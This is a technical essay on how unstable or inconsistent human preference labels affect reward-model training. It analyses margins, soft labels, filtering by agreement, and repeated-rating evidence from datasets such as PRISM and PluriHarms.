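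Adding the method to SimPO, a relative of DPO that already requires a fixed margin, improved all four models tested. Length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 rose by 1.1 to 5.7 points, and win rates on Arena-Hard rose by 2.2 to 6.7 points. For Mistral-7B, the method's lead over SimPO in average benchmark score was 2.1 points with no labels flipped, 1.4 with 10% flipped at random and 1.6 with 20% flipped. Most of the benefit therefore doesn't come from handling wrong labels. It also can't come from new information about people, since the margins depend on scores that the model learned from the same labels.

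### When strength is evidence

Stated strength of preference is most useful when the two responses are nearly equal. An annotator who always picks the correctly spelled version of a response can still call it only slightly better. If the annotator is indifferent, the target reward difference should be zero or near zero. This requires a soft label or a tie, because a required margin puts no upper limit on the difference.

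Soft labels based on strength have also done well in experiments. Kim and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Gemma model on human votes for Reddit answers, using the gap in votes as the strength. The model scored 7.23 on MT-bench, which rates conversations from 1 to 10, compared with 6.49 for plain DPO and 6.84 before preference training. On UltraFeedback, the scores were 7.53 with strength-based labels, 7.40 with plain DPO and 7.12 with uniform smoothing. Strength-based labels also cut the error in the model's predicted probabilities from 0.198 to 0.097.

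The scale γ still needs a justification. Kim's team tuned it for accuracy, but a developer could instead measure it by repeating questions. If none of the changed answers were errors, the repeat rates in the retest from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* correspond to leads of about 1.7 for "much better" and 0.9 for "slightly better".

If errors are common, annotators' strength ratings can amplify wrong labels. An annotator who misreads a request for 10 AM may mark the response with the wrong time "much better". If the reward model scores the correct response 2 points higher, the gradient from that label pushes the scores the wrong way with magnitude 0.88 under plain training, 0.99 with a required margin of 3 and 2.64 with a weight of 3. Strength estimated from the labels can understate how much a pair matters. Suppose annotators care strongly about getting medical answers right but choose wrongly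 40% of the time. Their labels split 60–40, so the reward model learns a lead of only 0.41, and a method that uses estimated strength as the weight mostly discounts these pairs, even though they need more careful labels.

If annotators construct a preference only when asked for one, its strength may be as temporary as the choice. HelpSteer2 annotators rated each response in a pair for helpfulness and also compared the two directly. The two measures had a correlation of 0.90 overall, but 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings still had a consistent winner in the direct comparison. A strength of zero on one question was therefore often not zero on the other, though the coarseness of the five-point scale may fully explain this. Asking annotators which of two preferences is stronger has the same problem, because they may never have considered whether encouragement matters more in a career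 question than accuracy does in a recipe.

In the nursing example, an annotator with an unpaid bill might mark the cautious response "much better" on the few days when money comes to mind, and the encouraging one "slightly better" on all the others. Weighting the labels by strength reduces the learned preference for encouragement from 80% to 57%. That is reasonable if the annotator really cares that much about lost income whenever it comes up, but wrong if a phrase in the question produced the strong answer. Before using strength as a margin or a weight, a developer should ask for it in at least two equivalent wordings and check whether the annotator gives the same rating.

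## Dropping pairs on which answers disagree

Developers can also drop pairs with unstable preferences. They may keep a pair only if the annotator stated a strong preference, only if several answers match, or only if a reward model agrees with the label. The answers may come from one person asked more than once or from several people asked once each. These cases differ because people can disagree about a pair even if none of them ever changes their own answer.

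### Keeping only strong preferences

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* kept only strong preferences. Eighty-seven people compared pairs of answers to their own ChatGPT queries, and one answer in each pair drew on stored facts about them. Attention checks and other quality controls left 821 judgments. The researchers dropped 148 ties and 382 "slightly better" choices, and used the remaining 291 pairs to train and test a reward model. They did this because of the retest described earlier, in which ten people repeated 75 comparisons. Agreement was 68.0% overall, 73.9% for "much better" choices and 58.6% for "slightly better" ones.

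This small retest supports only the modest conclusion that people change many of their answers, even about responses that differ a lot. (For each participant, a language model had picked the 15 pairs out of 100 whose responses differed most.) It doesn't show that weak preferences are useless. The 95% confidence intervals run from 41% to 75% for "slightly better" and from 60% to 84% for "much better", and they are probably too narrow because the 75 answers came from ten people and so aren't all independent. The chance level is also below 50%, since participants could answer "about the same". Someone who picked that option 18% of the time, as participants did overall, and otherwise answered at random would pick the same response again only 41% of the time.

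The dropped choices probably contained useful information. In the flip model, a label's value for fitting rewards is proportional to (1 − 2ε)², which equals 2R − 1, where R is retest agreement. This value is 0.17 for a "slightly better" label and 0.48 for a "much better" one. The 382 slight preferences would then be as useful as about 138 strong ones, nearly half as many as the study kept.

The trained model predicted 72.8% of the strong preferences correctly, which the paper describes as approaching the 73.9% retest rate. But a model might be able to exceed that rate, because a retest compares two unreliable answers, while a test of the model compares its prediction with only one. If people flip 15% of their answers, a perfect model would be right 85% of the time. The ceiling would be 73.9% only if every changed answer came from a tie, which seems unlikely when people called one response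 much better.

Accuracy also varied considerably within the clear pairs. It was 88.8% on the quarter where the model was most confident, and the paper's figures imply about 62% on the less confident half. The study reports no accuracy on the dropped judgments, which make up 65% of the total, so it is unknown whether the model would rate near-ties as close or confidently pick a winner.

### How matching answers change the learned preference

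Suppose an annotator picks A with probability p each time, and the developer asks about each pair k times and keeps it only if all the answers match. All k answers are A with probability pᵏ and B with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. Among the kept pairs, the odds of A are the original odds raised to the power k, so the learned reward margin is k times the original.

| True share for A | Kept if two answers match | Share for A among those | Kept if three match | Share for A among those |
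|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 60% | 52% | 69% | 28% | 77% |
| 80% | 68% | 94% | 52% | 98.5% |
| 95% | 90.5% | 99.7% | 86% | over 99.9% |

Dropping pairs on which two answers disagree improves the labels in the flip model. If an annotator always prefers A but slips 20% of the time, the filter raises the share of correct labels from 80% to 94%. In the consideration model, the same filter makes a real 80–20 preference look like a 94–6 one.

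The filter also leaves many ties in the data. In the coin-toss model with 68% retest agreement, 64% of pairs are ties, and half of those get the same answer twice by chance. Ties therefore make up 47% of the surviving pairs, and each has a randomly chosen winner that looks confirmed because the two answers agree.

Developers can undo the exaggeration by rescaling the rewards, but only if they know how many matches the filter required and the answers were independent. For example, if every margin is three times too large, dividing the rewards by three restores the original margins.

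However, filtering by retest can waste money even when every changed answer is a mistake. If 10,000 pairs are each labeled twice and the answers match 68% of the time, 6,800 pairs remain. In the flip model, these are worth about 5,300 perfect labels for fitting rewards. If new pairs cost no more than repeats, the same money could instead buy one answer on each of 20,000 different pairs, which would be worth 7,200 perfect labels.

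The formula also applies to answers from several people, but p then describes the population. In the nursing example, one annotator in ten always prefers the cautious response. The cautious response is preferred in 10% of labels when one annotator labels each pair, but in only 0.14% when three annotators label each pair and those on which they disagree are dropped, even though each annotator is consistent.

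### Training on unanimous pairs

Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, tested such a filter on reward models for Meta's social chatbots. Three annotators judged which of two responses was more engaging. One training set contained only the pairs on which all three agreed, another contained all the labels, including contradictory ones, and a third contained one randomly chosen label per pair. The researchers tested the models on pairs with one random label and on unanimous pairs. A pointwise model scores each response separately, while a pairwise model reads both and picks one.

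| Training data | Pointwise, random-label test | Pointwise, unanimous test | Pairwise, random-label test | Pairwise, unanimous test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of these labels | 59.0% | 66.8% | 59.1% | 67.1% |
| Unanimous pairs | 59.0% | 70.9% | 60.6% | 72.9% |
| All labels | 58.9% | 70.6% | 61.5% | 72.1% |
| One random label per pair | 60.2% | 71.0% | 60.7% | 72.5% |

The choice of training data made almost no difference to accuracy on unanimous test pairs. This fits the earlier result that a single label gives the same expected loss as a soft label. It also fits the calculation that keeping only pairs with matching answers triples every margin, since that leaves the ranking unchanged. Accuracy depends only on the ranking, so these results can't show whether training on unanimous pairs made the models overconfident.

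The choice of test data mattered more. Training raised the pointwise models' accuracy by about four points on unanimous pairs but by at most 1.2 points on the random-label test. Nie and colleagues conclude that single labels are too noisy to distinguish a trained model from the baseline.

Noise is probably only part of the explanation. If both tests drew on the same pairs, the random-label test included the unanimous ones, so a gain on those should have raised overall accuracy. If 45% of the pairs were unanimous, training on unanimous pairs would have lowered the pointwise model's accuracy on split pairs from 53% to 49%. A model that always chose the response preferred by the majority of two would have scored 67% on those pairs. The drop could be due to chance, but the models apparently learned very little about which response most people preferred on split pairs. A test restricted to unanimous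 pairs would not have shown this.

The experiment concerned engagement, which is a matter of taste. The researchers caution that factual tasks may need stricter agreement. They required stricter agreement in teaching the chatbot when to produce an image and how to describe it.

### What people disagree about

A filter on disagreement between people removes some kinds of question more than others. Zhang and colleagues found opposing preferences in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. They didn't count pairs where everyone had at most a slight preference. They developed a list of causes of disagreement from 100 contested pairs in each dataset. Three of the researchers then classified 50 more pairs from each, and agreed moderately with one another. A pair could have several causes, and the table shows the main ones.

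| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in writing | 14% | 22% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

One user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. The two answers had 356 and 53 words, and annotators disagreed about which was better. Another user asked the chatbot to pretend to be a database server. One response described itself as a server in ordinary sentences, while the other displayed a command prompt. Both are reasonable readings of the request. The last row of the table covers mistakes in the responses, which some annotators may miss and others may consider minor, so even that row doesn't count annotators' own slips.

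Annotators sometimes have strong, opposing preferences, so disagreement doesn't imply that the responses are nearly equal. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators found one response significantly better and others found the other significantly better. Dropping these pairs removes strong preferences from the training data. Some developers may have trained without such pairs unknowingly, because the original public release of HelpSteer2 excluded pairs with high disagreement.

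We can learn little from these findings about why one person changes an answer, because the researchers classified the pairs by reading them and nobody asked the annotators again. An annotator who prefers short responses may do so every time, or only when in a hurry.

### Letting a reward model decide

When a pair has been labeled only once, a reward model can be used to check the label. *Skywork-Reward-V2* applied this approach to 40 million preference pairs. Its developers trained a "gold" reward model on labels that people had verified. In one filter, they kept a pair only if its label agreed with this model and with either a group of language models or the best current reward model. They also tried reversing the labels of rejected pairs and adding them back.

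On an early version of the data, reward models trained on the original labels reached an average benchmark score of 72.2. Filtering raised the score to 79.0, and adding reversed pairs raised it to 83.0. When the developers filtered without human guidance, the scores were only 74.2 and 74.5.

To check the filter, people judged samples of the pairs whose labels it had kept and the pairs whose labels it had reversed. They agreed with the filter on 86% of the kept pairs and 92% of the reversed ones. When two older reward models were used as filters, agreement was only 69% to 72% on kept pairs and 57% to 61% on reversed ones. This is good evidence that most of the labels the filter reversed were originally wrong.

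But the large-scale filter worked on labels made by machines, because the developers put all the originally human-labelled pairs into an earlier stage of fewer than a million pairs. Most of the wrong labels were therefore not changes of mind. Better checking also explains part of the improvement. In a separate experiment, people raised the benchmark score by 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and the two responses, and by 3.2 points when they also had search engines, language models and detailed guidelines.

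When people really are divided, this kind of filter does more damage than a matching rule. If the gold model correctly favours the majority's choice, the filter removes or reverses every label for the other response. An 80% preference then looks like a 100% one, as it does when an ensemble flips the labels. A 60% preference does too, so rescaling the rewards afterwards can't separate the two. Halpern and colleagues show that if a model always picks the majority's choice, its squared error on each pair is at least the square of the minority's share, which is 0.04 for an 80–20 split and 0.16 for a 60–40 one.

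The 86% agreement on kept pairs is consistent with this problem. For example, agreement would be 86% if everyone preferred the same answer in 72% of pairs and opinion was evenly split on the other 28%. The developers acknowledge that their protocol may miss minority preferences and that not all the discarded pairs were wrong. They defend clear labels partly by citing an early observation that mixing opposite preferences led reward models to rely on superficial features such as formatting, though they did not study this in depth.

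*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) also supports filtering. A very small language model labelled pairs for training a larger one. Training on only the 30% of pairs that the small model labelled most confidently gave an average score of 70.0%, compared with 66.7% for all its labels and 65.7% for human labels. The score relies on a separate reward model, so it may partly measure agreement with that model. Still, a weak labeller's uncertain answers may be little better than guesses, and dropping them does less harm than dropping a person's considered but mild preference.

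### When dropping a pair is safe

Dropping a pair does little harm when the reason for dropping it is unrelated to which response people prefer. A failed attention check qualifies because it reflects the annotator's behaviour, not how close the responses are. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) goes further and proposes excluding annotators whose answers are inconsistent, but this also removes people who were given harder pairs.

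Dropping pairs is also fairly safe when the question has a checkable answer. If annotators disagree about whether a program runs, some of them are wrong, and the label may be useless until somebody runs the program. The gain from Skywork's reversed pairs suggests that correcting the label is better than dropping the pair.

Filtering is also easier to defend for tests than for training. Zhang's team argue that general benchmarks should include only prompts on which people agree, because a language model used as a judge tends to pick a winner even when people disagree. They inspected the 50 prompts in the WildBench benchmark that their model predicted would be most divisive. In all 21 cases where the dispute was over whether to comply or refuse, the judge preferred compliance. A response that asked the user for clarification lost in five of six cases. Removing such prompts makes the overall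 score fairer, but the developer then needs another test for contested questions.

Reward models can perform much worse on contested questions. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared models' scores with human ratings of 500 response pairs. For one 70-billion-parameter reward model, the rank correlation was 0.246 on all the pairs and 0.167 on the 375 with the most disagreement. Some decline is expected, because average ratings on contested pairs are probably closer together and therefore harder to rank.

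Close pairs matter most for teaching a reward model when to give similar scores. During reinforcement learning, it compares responses that the same language model wrote to the same prompt, and these often differ only in emphasis or wording. Skywork's annotators met many such pairs, including some where both responses asked the user for clarification in different words, and discarded those they couldn't decide on. Dropping a pair was reasonable if they couldn't tell which response was better, but if two clarifying questions were equally good, a tie label would have taught the model to score them equally.

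The effect of filtering on Skywork's finished models is unclear. Its eight-billion-parameter Llama model had a higher average on RewardBench 2 than all twelve comparison models, but nine of those models, most of them larger, beat it in the category for ties. It scored 81.2 on ties, while an older Skywork model of the same size scored 74.1, so filtering did not prevent improvement in that category.

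### Overconfidence on prompts missing from the data

A filter can remove nearly all the examples of one kind of prompt. The reward model will still score responses to such prompts, using what it learned from other prompts. Suppose the data contain factual questions, on which the longer response wins 95% of the time because it includes a needed detail, and career questions, on which people are evenly divided about length. A model trained on both can learn that length matters only for the factual questions. If a filter removes the career questions, the model may also give the longer career answer a 95% chance of winning. The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't shrink the difference between two responses' scores when the model has no relevant data.

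Filtering with a reward model could make this worse. If the filtering model scores long answers to career questions slightly higher, it keeps only the labels that favour the longer answer. Annotators who were evenly split then appear to prefer longer answers unanimously.

Missing data can make a reward model inaccurate even when the labels are perfect. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) built a toy problem with eight prompts and eight possible responses. For each prompt, an ideal annotator compared the best response with two others chosen at random. The resulting reward model's scores were still far from the correct rewards, which the researchers attribute to sparse coverage and disturbances in training. Every prompt appeared in the data, and they expect larger errors when prompts are missing.

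Meta's reward models were also less accurate on new data. On preference data from fixed conversations, their accuracy was 56% to 62% on batches collected after training, and 72% to 74% once the developers added a batch to the training data. The reward model for user conversations rated one release of the chatbot above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, but a measure of how much people used the chatbot fell by 2.9%. Nie's team blame the drop on optimization in areas where the reward model had low confidence, and now treat win rates above 65% as a warning. They did not trace the drop to filtering, but it shows that optimizing a chatbot against rewards the data don't support can make people use it less.

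Existing reward models are already too confident on ties. Zhang's team tested an earlier 27-billion-parameter Skywork model on MultiPref. On average, the model gave its favoured response an 84% chance of being preferred on pairs with a clear human preference, and 76% on pairs that most annotators had called a tie. A developer can check for this problem by setting aside a random sample of pairs before filtering and collecting several answers for each. If the model predicts 90% where people split 60–40, its margins are too large. Dividing all the rewards by one number helps only if the error is similar for factual questions, career advice and refusals.

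## Repeated ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

Whether a developer should correct, keep or drop an unstable label depends on what kind of answer it records. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) divide annotators' answers into four kinds and propose a test and a remedy for each. They then look for them in PRISM and PluriHarms, two public datasets of human ratings. Their paper is titled *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* and has also circulated as *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*.

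### Four kinds of response

| Kind of response | Origin | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator has no preference and answers because the task requires it | Repeat the same item later | Drop the answer or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The annotator forms a preference from whatever stands out at the time | Ask again in equivalent words | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
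| Measurement artifact | The annotator misreads the item or misunderstands the task | Look for illogical ratings | Fix the question or screen the annotators |
| Genuine preference | The annotator has a real attitude, which may be weak | The answer passes the other tests | Train on it |

A genuine preference should also fit the person's related opinions and predict what they do. Differences in how people understand a word are one kind of measurement artifact. For example, one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another emotionally supportive. Both will answer consistently, so repeating or rewording the question won't reveal the difference. Researchers would have to interview annotators or compare how different groups answer to find it.

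The table has no row for indifference. Indifference fails the same test as a non-attitude, so a developer who follows the table would drop real ties along with non-attitudes.

Weak preferences cause a similar problem. Ghafouri and colleagues count a weakly formed attitude as a genuine preference, which a developer can train on. But an annotator who picks A 75% of the time because of a weak preference gives matching answers only 62.5% of the time when the question is repeated. The paper's appendix treats annotators whose two-way choices match about half the time as likely sources of non-attitudes, and recommends at least 15 to 20 repeated items per annotator. Twenty repeats are too few to separate weak preferences from none. An annotator whose preferences are all 75–25 has an 18% chance of matching on ten or fewer, and one who answers at random has a 13% chance of matching on 13 or more.

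### The 44 pairs from PRISM

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries and recorded 8,011 of their conversations with 21 language models. Each participant wrote an opening message, received up to four replies from different models, and rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 without showing it. The highest-rated model then continued the conversation, giving two replies to every further message, and the participant rated both. Researchers still use these ratings to personalize chatbots, as in *PRISM-X* (2026).

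Ghafouri's team searched PRISM for near-identical items that the same person had rated at least 15 points apart, and found 136 pairs. In 44 of them, the prompt, the reply and the model were the same. The ratings in these pairs differed by 15 to 90 points, and by 35 on average. The researchers read each pair and sorted it into one of the four kinds.

| Content of the prompt | Pairs | Non-attitude | Constructed | Artifact | Genuine |
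|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greetings, thanks and similar | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Facts | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Opinion or taste | 10 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Ethics and politics | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Writing and other tasks | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 44 | 25 (57%) | 14 (32%) | 4 (9%) | 1 (2%) |

In the most extreme case, one participant said hello and rated the same friendly greeting from the model 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers could not think of a preference that would explain this, so they called it a non-attitude. Another participant asked whether Kanye West is a good role model and rated the same neutral answer 87 and 54. The researchers classed these ratings as a constructed preference, because a neutral answer can seem either balanced or evasive. The artifacts include one person's ratings of 47 and 1 for a reply that merely repeated the user's question. The only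 genuine preference came from someone who rated a model's agreement with a political statement 63 and 85.

The classification depends heavily on the content. Ghafouri and colleagues coded the type of content, the quality of the reply, the pattern of scores, whether different standards of judgment conflicted, and whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference on the matter. They judged that nobody could have one about a greeting, and this was their main reason for calling a changed rating a non-attitude. All 18 pairs in the top row are non-attitudes, as this criterion would lead us to expect. They say that content informed the classification without dictating it. They see the strong association between the two as support for their categories, but much of it comes from how they defined those categories.

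The scores offer little independent support for this classification, since the average gap was 36.5 points for non-attitudes and 33.1 for constructed preferences. The researchers acknowledge that an extreme non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference could look identical. Their scheme tests for a constructed preference by rewording the question, but these 44 pairs contain only exact repeats. They classified 14 of the changes as constructed preferences because they could see more than one reasonable way to judge the reply.

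### Small gaps and untouched sliders

The 57% and 32% are shares of the changed answers, so they don't show how common either kind is in the whole dataset. Ghafouri's team selected pairs with gaps of at least 15 points and left out identical pairs with smaller gaps, so, as they note, they can't estimate how many of the consistent answers were non-attitudes or constructed preferences. For example, someone who rates every greeting 100 out of habit may have no more of a preference than someone who rates the same greeting 10, 50 and 100.

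Kirk and colleagues had already examined identical replies without selecting for large rating gaps. They found 44 cases (a different set, despite the same number) where one participant had rated the same reply to the same prompt more than once, usually because two related models had produced it. The median gap was 1 point, the average was 5.8, and three quarters of the gaps were about 6 points or less. One person rated the same greeting from three models 97, 93 and 97. These results show that large gaps between identical replies are unusual, but participants mostly saw the copies together, so the results don't show that ratings stay stable over days.

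Many of the ratings that Ghafouri's team describe as coming from different occasions may also have been given at the same time. After the opening message, PRISM participants rated two replies from the same model in each turn, and a model sometimes produces the same short reply twice. Most of the 44 pairs could have arisen this way, though the three greetings could not all have come from one turn. A participant who saw two identical replies might have rated one and ignored the other.

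Kirk and colleagues found a spike in the ratings at exactly 50, which they attribute to participants who didn't move the slider. Four of the nine PRISM examples that Ghafouri and colleagues print, including the greeting, contain a score of 50. If the 50s came from untouched sliders, those pairs would be measurement artifacts, and the right remedy would be to make people move the slider before continuing.

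The paper's main table gives the 136 pairs as 19.9% of similar pairs, which implies about 680 similar pairs in total, but a later check with the same similarity threshold reports 24,138 inconsistent pairs out of 43,933, or 55%. PRISM can't contain that many repeated replies, but its opening turns alone contain up to 48,066 pairs of different replies to the same prompt, at six pairs per conversation. The check therefore probably compared different replies, and a gap of 15 points between them may simply mean that the participant liked one better.

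For a reward model trained on choices, a changed rating matters only if it changes which answer is preferred. Suppose the participant who asked about Kanye West rated another answer 70. The neutral answer would be preferred if rated 87 but not if rated 54. If the other answer were rated 30, the neutral answer would be preferred in both cases, so the 33-point change would not affect the label. Ghafouri's team suggest setting the threshold for inconsistency at the smallest change that would reverse a preference, although they used fixed thresholds themselves.

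For answers like this one, they recommend asking about each quality separately. The participant could say whether the answer was fair and whether it addressed the question, and the developer could then decide how much weight to give each. Dropping the pair would lose the useful information that this person cares about both qualities.

### Reworded prompts in PluriHarms

In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate the same 150 prompts from 0 (harmless) to 100 (as harmful as possible). No prompt appears twice, so Ghafouri's team used a measure of similarity in meaning to find seven pairs of related prompts, three of which they judged equivalent. The table gives the average ratings and the share of annotators who rated the two prompts in a pair more than 30 points apart.

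| Subject of the equivalent prompts | Average ratings | More than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| Where Goldman Sachs executives studied | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

Across the three pairs, 16.7% of the comparisons differed by more than 30 points. One annotator rated one reactor prompt 100 and the other 0. Ghafouri and colleagues call these large differences constructed preferences because, they argue, the annotators responded to the wording instead of the request.

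Of the two technical pairs, the app prompts have nearly the same average rating, so the annotators who changed their ratings must have moved in both directions, and averaging over many people removes most of the effect. The reactor prompts differ by 15 points on average, and adding more annotators would not remove that difference. The reactor prompts may also not be equivalent. One asks how to raise reactivity rapidly while ignoring alarms, and the other asks for a plan to maximize power output while suppressing automatic shutdown. Some annotators may have taken the second for a badly conceived engineering question. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and the paper says that independent checks would strengthen the result.

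Lack of knowledge is another possible explanation. In a later appendix, Ghafouri and colleagues write that annotators without the expertise to judge prompts about reactors or hacking may produce non-attitudes. If so, many of these answers would belong in a different category and need a different remedy. Better wording helps an annotator weighing two considerations, but one who doesn't know what boron does in a reactor needs an explanation or a different task.

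In the other four pairs, the researchers judged one prompt more harmful than the other. Annotators rated that prompt more than 15 points lower than its partner in 7.9% of comparisons, and the researchers interpret these answers as non-attitudes. For example, one person gave 100 to a request for a description of children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version. The researchers acknowledge that this person may have confused the two ends of the scale.

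Across the seven pairs of prompts in PluriHarms, ratings differed by at least 15 points in 240 of 673 comparisons (36%). This count treats some sensible answers as inconsistent. About 106 of the 240 differed in the direction the researchers expected, because the annotator had noticed that one prompt was worse.

### Lower harm ratings from less consistent annotators

Ghafouri's team also compared how consistent annotators were across all of PluriHarms. They sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm and privacy, and calculated the variance of each annotator's ratings within a theme. They then divided it by the variance expected from a random selection of the same number of that annotator's ratings. A ratio near 1 means that the annotator's ratings vary as much within themes as across themes, and the team counted a lower ratio as more consistent.

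Annotators with above-median ratios rated harm 13.2 points lower on average than the others. The correlation between an annotator's ratio and average harm rating was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is linked to more permissive judgments. They also report that removing the less consistent annotators flipped the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts.

This ratio compares ratings of different prompts, which may deserve different ratings even if they share a theme, so it doesn't measure whether people repeat their answers.

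| Annotator | Self-harm prompts | Harmless prompts | Average rating | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rates every harmful prompt at the maximum | 100 each | 10 each | 55 | 0 |
| Rates harmful prompts by severity | 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 | 10 each | 40 | 0.23 |

Both annotators might give the same ratings a week later, yet the one who distinguishes degrees of harm looks less consistent and more permissive. Some of the reported correlation could come from people who use the top of the scale for anything harmful. Somebody who rates every prompt near 100, including harmless ones, does not look consistent by this ratio, because their ratings vary at least as much within themes as overall. The same person would look almost perfectly consistent on an ordinary retest.

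Permissive ratings can also reflect opinions. Li's team found that male, liberal or more educated annotators tended to rate prompts as less harmful, while those with more experience of online toxicity rated them as more harmful. These and other traits explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, and Ghafouri's team found no trait that usefully predicted the inconsistency ratio. So the less consistent annotators aren't simply one demographic group, though they may still hold stable views.

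Li and colleagues also showed GPT-4.1 a person's ratings of 100 prompts and had it predict that person's ratings of the other 50. Its predictions were off by 19.6 points on average, compared with 25.4 points when it instead saw ratings averaged across all annotators. Individual ratings therefore contain personal patterns that a model can learn. If this improvement were just as large for the less consistent half of the annotators, their lower ratings would be hard to dismiss as noise.

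The 18.6% figure is also uncertain. The appendix describes a simulation that repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and recorded whether most of them rated its harm above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half of annotators flipped 17 of the 150 labels (11.3%) compared with drawing from everyone, and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped 11. The total of 28 flips is 18.7% of 150, so the 18.6% figure may count both kinds of flip, but the paper doesn't say how it was calculated.

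Ordinary data would probably produce fewer flips, because Li's team chose borderline prompts, drawing 64% of them from the middle three of eleven harm levels. On prompts with average ratings near 50, any group of annotators who rate 13 points higher will reverse many majority labels, whatever the reason for the difference. The flips therefore show that the choice of annotators affects the labels, but not which labels were right.

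### Errors that favour one answer

If the permissive ratings are errors, the robust DPO correction can't handle them, because it assumes that labels flip equally often in both directions. Suppose people answering carefully would prefer a refusal, A, to a compliant reply, B, 60% of the time. The table compares two kinds of error that each make 12% of the labels wrong.

| Errors | Recorded share for A | Share for A after correction with ε = 0.12 |
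|---|---|---|
| Equally likely in both directions | 57.6% | 60% |
| A recorded as B a fifth of the time, never the reverse | 48% | 47.4% |

When errors are equally likely in both directions, A keeps its majority and the correction restores the right share. One-sided errors give B the majority. The correction then makes the result slightly worse, even though it uses the right overall error rate, because it moves every share away from 50%.

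The correct adjustment would be to divide 48% by 0.8, but the developer would have to know how often errors occur in each direction. Ghafouri and colleagues are sympathetic to noise models that represent such one-sided errors, but the developer cannot estimate the two rates from the labels alone. The developer would also have to know that the tendency towards B is an error. If it is the annotators' opinion, 48% is the correct share.

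PluriHarms offers only indirect evidence that this happens in reward modelling, because its annotators rated users' requests and never saw replies. If annotators showed a similar tendency when comparing replies, a reward model trained on their labels would learn to favour compliance with doubtful requests.

### One reliability score per annotator

The paper's appendix suggests using consistency to weight the training data:

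loss = Σ (reliability of annotator a) × (loss on the labels from annotator a), summed over annotators

The reliability score combines four measures. The first three are how well an annotator's answers match when an item is repeated, when it is reworded, and when the two replies swap places. The fourth is how well the annotator's answers fit with their answers to related items. The developer can average the four, use the lowest, or check them in sequence.

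A single inconsistency score does not separate people who have no preference from people who construct one, as the taxonomy does. The coin-toss annotator and the annotator in the consideration model both have 68% retest agreement, so a score based on retests gives their labels the same weight. But under the taxonomy, the remedy is to drop or down-weight answers from people who have no preference, and to improve the question for people who construct one.

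Weighting can also change the balance between opinions. Suppose ten annotators label the nursing question. Five always prefer the cautious response. The other five choose the encouraging one 80% of the time and the cautious one when they think of the lost income. Caution then gets 60% of the labels. If each annotator is weighted by their retest agreement, those in the second group get a weight of 0.68 each, and the share for caution rises to 68%. Annotators who can see both sides therefore lose influence to those who see only one. If all ten wavered equally, their weights would be equal and the model would learn the same preference as before.

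The measure based on related items could penalize people with well-considered views. An annotator may prefer responses that encourage someone who plans to retrain as a nurse but caution someone who plans to live off poker winnings. Both preferences might be stable, but they would look incoherent if the developer treated both prompts as tests of a general taste for encouragement.

Weighting by annotator also fits poorly with what Ghafouri's team found in PluriHarms. In their model of the inconsistency ratio, the variance was 0.008 between annotators and 0.036 between themes, so consistency depended much more on the subject than on the person. Giving less weight to all of a person's ratings because they rated greetings inconsistently would also discount their firm opinions on abortion. The appendix does describe weights for individual items, and it advises developers to review flagged annotators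 and items before excluding them. Those suggestions suit the evidence better than a single score per annotator.

Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting of this kind improves reward models. A fair experiment would compare it with dropping the same number of labels at random, and test the models on new labels from all annotators, including the less consistent ones. Any gain may be small, since Meta's reward models were about equally accurate whether trained on unanimous pairs or on all labels.

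### Inattention and cost

Ghafouri's team argue that inattention doesn't explain the inconsistent ratings. They say that PluriHarms excluded people who failed attention checks, and that the remaining annotators rated clear-cut prompts sensibly, whereas carelessness should have affected those prompts too.

The three equivalent pairs support this reply better than the single case of 100 and 0 does, since anyone can make one mistake in 150 ratings. Only 5% of annotators rated the Goldman Sachs prompts more than 30 points apart, but 24% did so for the reactor prompts. Careless ratings would show up at least as often on the Goldman Sachs pair, where nearly everyone's rating is close to zero, so carelessness that affected all prompts equally could explain only a small part of the difference. People may still read technical prompts less carefully. Attention checks also don't guarantee that people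 will notice what they chose, since participants in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) missed 91% of secretly swapped preferences.

For PRISM, the researchers reply that inattention wouldn't produce non-attitudes on greetings and constructed preferences on contested questions. This argument is weaker because they sorted the changes into these categories based on content, so inattentive ratings of greetings and of political questions would also have ended up in different categories.

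They respond to the concern about cost by arguing that even a few repeated items are useful. In their example, five annotators each rate 2,000 items at $0.50 per rating. Repeating 5% of the items adds 500 ratings and $250 to a budget of $5,000. They recommend placing at least 20 other items between the two showings of an item, and using separate sessions where possible. Adding reworded items raises the extra cost to 15–25%. A full study, with retests after one or two weeks and interviews with annotators, adds at least 50%.

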